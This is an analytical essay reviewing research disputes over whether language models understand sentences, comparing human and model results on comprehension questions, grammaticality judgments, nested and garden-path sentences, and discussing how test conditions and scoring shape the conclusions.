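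As models improve, they may also make too few mistakes for AUROC to be reliable. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of .919 for GPT-5, which made only six mistakes in 108 questions. GPT-5.5 made none, so its AUROC is undefined. Its calibration can still be measured, and its average confidence of 79% was about 21 points below its 100% accuracy.

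## A comprehension test read in two opposite ways

Two groups of researchers have used the same 40 yes-or-no questions about two-line texts to reach opposite conclusions about whether language models understand what they read. Anyone who reads English can check the answers, which ought to make them easier to interpret than confidence ratings. The groups disagree mostly about how to test people and how to score models.

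### Forty questions about who did what to whom

For *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 short texts, each with a question. The texts join simple statements about three or five named people with *and*, using common verbs and no pronouns or negations. One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, which she did. Another is "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly, where the expected answer is no. The answer to half of the questions is yes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

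The researchers tested ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral between December 2023 and February 2024. Each model answered every question three times at any length and three times when told to use one word. The 400 human participants each answered 20 of the questions three times, and half of the participants were told to use one word. The paper reports 26,680 answers, although the 24,000 from people and 1,680 from models add up to 25,680.

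People were right about 90% of the time. The models' combined accuracy was not reliably different from chance, but individual models varied widely. ChatGPT-4 got 83%, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and Bard did significantly worse than chance. The models also changed their answers more often than people did. Bard gave the same answer all three times on 66% of questions and Falcon on 83%. Both figures are far above the 25% expected from random guessing, but a reader who has understood a two-line text has little reason to change an answer.

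Dentella and colleagues anticipate the objection that ChatGPT-4 should represent the models. They reply that the best model is worse than the best people, because 51 of the 400 people made no mistakes and ChatGPT-4 made some. This comparison is lopsided because the other 349 people also made mistakes, and a perfect score took 240 correct answers from ChatGPT-4 but only 60 from each person.

The mistakes themselves are better evidence. Gemini was given the text "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether anyone had read to Franck. The answer is yes, since both Franck and John did, but Gemini replied at length that it was impossible to say without knowing more, for example about John's reading material. Dentella and colleagues conclude from the errors and the instability that the models "lack a real understanding of language", perhaps because they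 have no operation that combines the meanings of words according to grammar.

### The same questions without rereading

In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the original study overestimated people and underestimated the models. The original participants saw each text and its question on one screen, so they could search the text for the answer. Rakshit and colleagues gave the questions to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

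The table shows their results beside the models' results. The scores for ChatGPT-4 and Falcon come from the preprint of the reply, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025).

| Who answered | How | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People, original study | Text and question together | 90% |
| People, new study | Text and question together | 85.2% |
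| People, new study | Question after the text | 73.0% |
| ChatGPT-4 | One-word answers | 81% |
| Falcon | One-word answers | 76% |
| Llama 2 | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" | 100% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | Direct answers | 100% |

Even with the text in view, the new participants did worse than the original ones. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two trivial attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they think Dentella and colleagues counted in the original scores. Dentella and colleagues say they left the checks out. Counting them would have made little difference, because they made up only 5% of the trials. Perfect answers on those trials would raise a score of 85.2% on the rest to 85.9% overall.

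Rakshit and colleagues think the version without rereading is the better comparison, because people normally take in language once and go back only when they have failed to understand. That is a good reason to study human comprehension this way, but a weaker reason to compare the result with a model's, since, as they point out, a model has the whole text available when it answers. When people could see the text too, they beat all seven of the original models, though ChatGPT-4 was only about four points behind, and scored lower than o1-mini and GPT-5, which reason before they answer. Falcon's three-point lead over people who couldn't reread is too small to mean much with only 40 questions.

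Sixteen of the 40 questions ask about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. Someone who reads that Molly kissed Donna may well assume that Donna kissed Molly back. The text doesn't settle whether she did, so "no" is correct only if we assume that nothing happened beyond the events described. Rakshit and colleagues found that people made more mistakes on these questions in all three sets of human data. Bard and Gemini did too, and Llama 2's probabilities favored the right answer less strongly. Rakshit and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models respond to the same suggestion that the act was mutual. A sharper test would separate the questions by expected answer, since this inference should cause mistakes only where the answer is no.

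Dentella and colleagues also had to decide whether the models' longer replies were right. Asked whether Molly hugged John, Mixtral correctly replied that the text didn't give enough information, but the researchers marked it wrong. They also marked Falcon wrong for saying that Molly had laughed at Andrew, although that was in the text and the expected answer was yes. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge all 840 longer replies, with at least five judges per question, and changed a mark only if 80% of the judges disagreed with it. As a result, 191 replies (22.7%) went from wrong to right and 54 (6.4%) from right to wrong, a net gain of about 16 percentage points for the models.

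The new marks are imperfect too. The judges came from the same online pool as the people who got between 15% and 27% of the questions wrong, and on well over a third of the replies they didn't reach 80% agreement in either direction. It's fair to conclude that the original scores for longer replies were too low, but nobody knows by exactly how much.

Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities Llama 2 gave to "yes" and "no" after each question, instead of scoring its replies. The right answer was more likely on all 40 questions. The confidence and grammar studies found the same gap between a model's probabilities and its replies. The result shows that Llama 2 had the information needed to answer, but it is hard to compare with 73% or 85%, which are scores for people's answers. Contamination is unlikely to explain the result, since Meta released Llama 2 before Dentella and colleagues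 ran their test. Contamination is harder to rule out for GPT-5, which came out after the test was public.

The reply also covers a few odd sentences from the opening of the original paper, where GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had mostly disagreed with linguists. One is "Dogs dogs dog dogs", which is grammatical if the third word is a verb. Rakshit and colleagues asked people to rate seven such sentences from 1 to 7, and report that people disagreed with the linguists on six. They drew the line between grammatical and ungrammatical at 3.5, but the middle of the scale is 4, and a line there gives five disagreements based on the ratings in the preprint. On either count, a model that agreed with the linguists on these sentences would have been less like ordinary readers.

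### Different standards for people and models

An earlier round of this dispute concerned grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three models whether sentences were grammatical. The models scored near chance, changed their answers and tended to say yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that producing grammatical sentences doesn't require the ability to judge them when asked. They compared the probabilities the models gave to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found that the models agreed well with people.

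Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this applies different standards to people and models. People judged one sentence at a time, while the probability method tests which of two sentences the model prefers. If probabilities contain a judgment like a person's, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For two versions of GPT-3, the best cutoff they found sorted only about 60% of the sentences correctly, roughly what the models had scored when asked for their judgments.

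The objection is right about the mismatch, but the cutoff isn't a fair test of grammatical knowledge. Long sentences and sentences with rare words have low probabilities even when they are grammatical, and researchers use matched pairs to cancel this out. These pairs show whether a model favors good grammar when other things are equal, but they don't show that it can do what the human participants did.

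Dentella's team doesn't seem to have answered the 2026 reply directly. The closest thing to an answer is *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025), which tested grammar again on three models of increasing size, up to ChatGPT-4. Its full title states the conclusion that size matters but larger models still do not comprehend language on a par with people.

### What a fair comparison has to match

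Psychologists who compare people with animals have long known that an animal may fail a test because it hasn't understood what the experimenter wants. *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (Lampinen, 2024) applies this point to language models. Models learn from jokes, hurried forum posts and bad translations as well as careful prose, so a bare prompt gives them little indication that they should continue with correct grammar. Lampinen compares such a prompt to shouting a question at a stranger in the street.

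Lampinen's example is a study of nested sentences. After "The actors that the boy behind the daughters", the next verb has to agree with *boy*, so the correct form is *interrupts*, not *interrupt*. This version is the hardest because the other two nouns are plural. In the original research, people had 40 practice trials and feedback on every answer, while the models had neither.

Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, by comparing the probabilities of the two verb forms. Without examples, it got 91.8% of the hardest sentences wrong. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the model was systematically choosing the plural verb. Putting two correct sentences such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" before each question reduced its error rate to 19.2%, and eight reduced it to 15.8%, both lower than people's. None of the examples came from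 the hardest condition or used words from the test.

Chinchilla can't have learned English agreement from two sentences, so the examples more likely showed what kind of text to continue. Lampinen checked this by using eight examples with several nouns and verbs but no nesting, and Chinchilla's error rate was still well below people's. Lampinen also searched the training data and found none of the test sentences.

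Practice may matter for people too. When Lampinen reanalyzed the original human data, people were not clearly better than chance the first time they met the hardest sentences after training. Only 55 people finished the experiment, and each saw that kind of sentence five times, so it is uncertain whether they improved over the session. The human and model tests also still differ, because people read Italian and looked for errors anywhere up to the end of the sentence, while the models read English and had to pick the next word.

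The table puts Lampinen's study and the 40 questions together.

| What to match | Where people and models differed | What happened when researchers changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and practice | People had 40 trials with feedback, and models had none (nested sentences) | Eight examples cut Chinchilla's errors from 91.8% to 15.8% |
| Access to the text | Models always had it, and people had it only in some versions (40 questions) | People fell from 85.2% to 73.0% without it |
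| Order and repetition | People answered in one format, and models did the open format and then the one-word format (40 questions) | Nobody has tested this |
| Scoring | Models wrote long replies that researchers had to interpret, and people wrote one word (40 questions) | Marks changed on 29% of the long replies |

Rakshit and colleagues think that the models in the original study could see their earlier answers, and that a model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its last answer was wrong, so they decline to compare how consistent people and models are. That seems too cautious, since asking each question in a fresh conversation would remove the problem.

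Identical test conditions for people and models are also not always possible or desirable. A text that disappears makes the test more like listening for people and makes no sense for a model. Researchers have to decide whether to measure what a reader can work out with the text at hand or how well people and models follow language as it arrives, and then report the comparison that fits.

Lampinen's other rule is to test people too, instead of assuming that anyone can follow a nested sentence and counting every model error as a sign that the model can't.

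### What one average hides

Most of the people in one large study failed its comprehension questions. The study, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. Four kinds were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to a structure that later words rule out. In "The chef hired last month worked overtime", a reader may at first think the chef did the hiring.

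Of the other three kinds, one is hard because it is doubly nested, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". The second contains two similar nouns that are easy to mix up, such as "banker" and "barber". The third has several negatives, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally means that all head injuries can be ignored.

Each person saw a single sentence, one word at a time at two words a second, and then had five seconds to answer one question. Showing each person only one sentence prevents fatigue and learning. People were right 28.3% of the time overall. That is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so most must have settled on the wrong reading or run out of time.

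GPT-5, set to a low level of reasoning, was right about two thirds of the time, but its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It scored 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the three other kinds of hard sentence, while people scored 25.8% and 32.4% respectively. The garden-path average combines four quite different results. The table also shows GPT-5's score on a plain version of each sentence, such as "The chef which was hired last month worked overtime", and its score at a high level of reasoning.

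| Sentence | People | GPT-5, low reasoning | GPT-5, plain version, low reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off." | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| "The complex houses married soldiers." | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime." | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |
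| Average of the four garden paths | 25.8% | 46.8% | 64.5% | 88.5% |
| Average of the other three kinds | 32.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 93.0% |

I calculated the last two rows, for plain versions and for high reasoning, by averaging the paper's figures. The high-reasoning scores come from one prompt instead of eight.

For the soldiers and the chef, GPT-5 does more than 30 points worse on the misleading version, so the structure clearly causes trouble. For the deer, the plain version is no easier. It says that the deer ran into the woods while the man hunted, and the question asks whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, because the sentence doesn't say what he was hunting. People got only 19.1% of these plain sentences right. A reader who says yes is making a sensible guess, much like the reader who supposes that Donna kissed Molly back. The low score reflects how literally people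 must read to match the answer key, and only partly how well they follow grammar.

Low reasoning also accounts for much of GPT-5's trouble. With more reasoning, the gap between its scores on garden-path sentences and on the other sentences shrinks from 47 points to under five. The 46.8% score therefore reflects one reasoning setting, not GPT-5's general ability to understand misleading sentences.

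In the same study, how humanlike a model seems depends heavily on the comparison. Amouyal and colleagues found that o4-mini put the seven kinds of sentence in nearly the same order of difficulty as people did (a rank correlation of 0.93), though it averaged 63% and people 28%. They also checked whether each model did worse on the hard version of a sentence than on the plain one, as people do. Often only models of middling ability fit this pattern, since weak models can do badly on both versions and strong models can do well on both. On the nested sentences, the smallest Llama model fit the pattern, with 33% against 83% for the plain version, but the 90-billion-parameter one did not, with 88% against 80%.

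### From a match to understanding

Now suppose that a model passes every fairness check and still answers as people do, item by item. Someone who concludes that it understands the sentences is relying on three premises:

1. The task measures understanding in people.
2. The model does the task for the same reason people do.
3. No cue, contamination or scoring choice explains the match.

The 40 questions give a reason to doubt that the task measures understanding in people. Taking the text away lowered people's scores by 12 points, though it can't have changed how well they knew English. Their scores therefore depend on memory, patience, and willingness to ignore what the text suggests, as well as on comprehension. Tasks without right answers, such as the *roar* question, are even further from measuring understanding.

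Still, a task can require understanding without measuring it precisely. Someone who knew no English would do no better than chance on the 40 questions and would have no basis for choosing a metaphor. For people, then, a good score is strong evidence of at least basic comprehension, but a difference between 85% and 90% shows little. This supports only a weak form of the premise, from which the argument can conclude at most that a model has the minimum understanding the task requires.

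The hardest premise to defend is that the model does the task for the same reason people do, and research on reading gives good grounds for doubting it. People read a word faster when they could predict it. Until about 2022, the language models that best predicted the next word also best fit human reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this relationship then reversed. Newer models predict the next word better than people can, and their predictions fit human reading times worse.

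Oh and Linzen trace this to two kinds of memory, one of the training data and one of the text at hand. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model is likely to predict *Tupelo* from its training data, though many readers don't know the answer. An English-speaking child has encountered at most about 100 million words by age 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Within the text at hand, a model's access to earlier words doesn't fade, so it predicts a repeated passage almost perfectly, while people reading it a second time speed up much less. This fits GPT-5's near-perfect answers about nested sentences, which overload human memory.

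People and models may get similar scores on questions about garden-path sentences for different reasons. According to Oh and Linzen, people slow down sharply at the word that rules out their first reading, but models' probabilities predict only mild difficulty there, possibly because a model can track several possible structures at once. Yet Amouyal and colleagues found that models often answer questions about these sentences wrongly. If both findings hold for the same models, a model can give the same wrong answer as a person without having had the same difficulty at that word. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in discarding a misreading, but they call this a conjecture and haven't tested it.

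A defender can answer that a model doesn't have to work the way people do to understand. After all, perfect recall wouldn't stop a person from understanding what they read. I find this convincing up to a point, but it changes the argument. The match with people was supposed to be the evidence, and if models can reach the same answers differently, we need some other account of which ways of reaching them count as understanding. Theories that require sensory experience, like the embodied view of color words, would exclude learning from text alone, which other theories accept.

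Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, draw a more limited conclusion from the match. They argue that if a model's pattern of performance fits people's, researchers may use the model to predict what people will do, whatever goes on inside it. Success on several tasks then gives some confidence about the next one. This depends on reasonable choices in adapting the task for a model, linking the model's output to a human measure, and comparing the two. Giving GPT-3 capital letters in place of large print is a doubtful way to adapt a task, and using probabilities in place of reaction times is a doubtful way to link output to a human measure.

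Their defense supports prediction but not understanding. But Shah and Varma also point out that studies rarely look at how a model's scores on different tasks correlate. Researchers could check this, and it would be a real test of the premise. People's abilities are correlated in known ways, so a model that did each task the way people do should show a similar pattern of strengths. A model that matched people on each task but didn't show this pattern would probably be doing the tasks in a different way.

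**No cue, contamination or scoring choice explains the match.** Surface cues in the wording of the answer options have produced good scores on metaphor tests, and the training data for most commercial models are secret, so a critic can always propose another cue or leak. The scoring is just as open to doubt, since Llama 2 got 66% or 100% on the same 40 questions depending on whether the researchers marked its replies or compared its probabilities.

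The reply is that these are ordinary experimental problems that researchers can solve one at a time. Lampinen's search of the training data directly checks for contamination, and testing interpretation on unpublished poems avoids the problem. It is unreasonable to demand that a study exclude every conceivable cue, because no experiment on people does that either. A researcher can fairly ask that someone has tested the obvious alternatives and that the result holds under more than one reasonable way of scoring. Better experiments can establish this premise more clearly than the other two.

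Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only an inference to the best explanation. Understanding would lead us to expect a match, but so would other things, and the premises make those less likely without ruling them out.

### From failure to a lack of understanding

By contrast, Dentella and colleagues conclude from poor and unstable answers that the models do not understand the texts. Their argument assumes that anything that understood the texts would pass the test, and that neither the conditions nor the scoring caused the failure.

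People are a counterexample to the first of these. They understand English, yet they fail 27% of the time on the 40 questions without rereading and more than 70% of the time on the sentences that Amouyal and colleagues used. Dentella and colleagues attribute people's errors to limits on processing and differences in interpretation, such as reading *kiss* as mutual, but attribute models' errors to a lack of understanding. Leivada and colleagues accuse their opponents of applying different standards to people and models, and Dentella and colleagues seem to do the same in the opposite direction.

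Their defense is that people can get a hard sentence right on reflection, while models have no similar excuse for errors. That was a reasonable view of the seven models they tested. It fits GPT-5 much less well, since more reasoning raised its average on garden-path sentences from 46.8% to 88.5%. Chinchilla also did worse than chance on nested sentences until it saw two examples. In both cases, a failure that looked like missing knowledge depended on how the researchers tested the model.

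A failure can still be good evidence that a model didn't understand. Gemini's answer about Franck is an example, because the text it was given states the answer, and no reasonable inference leads to a different one. A critic would want to know whether Gemini also failed when the question was asked in a fresh conversation, reworded, or preceded by a few examples, and when its probabilities were scored instead of its reply. If it failed every time, it would be hard to maintain that it had understood the sentence. One failure in one format is much weaker evidence, and a failure by a model from early 2024 shows very little about later models.
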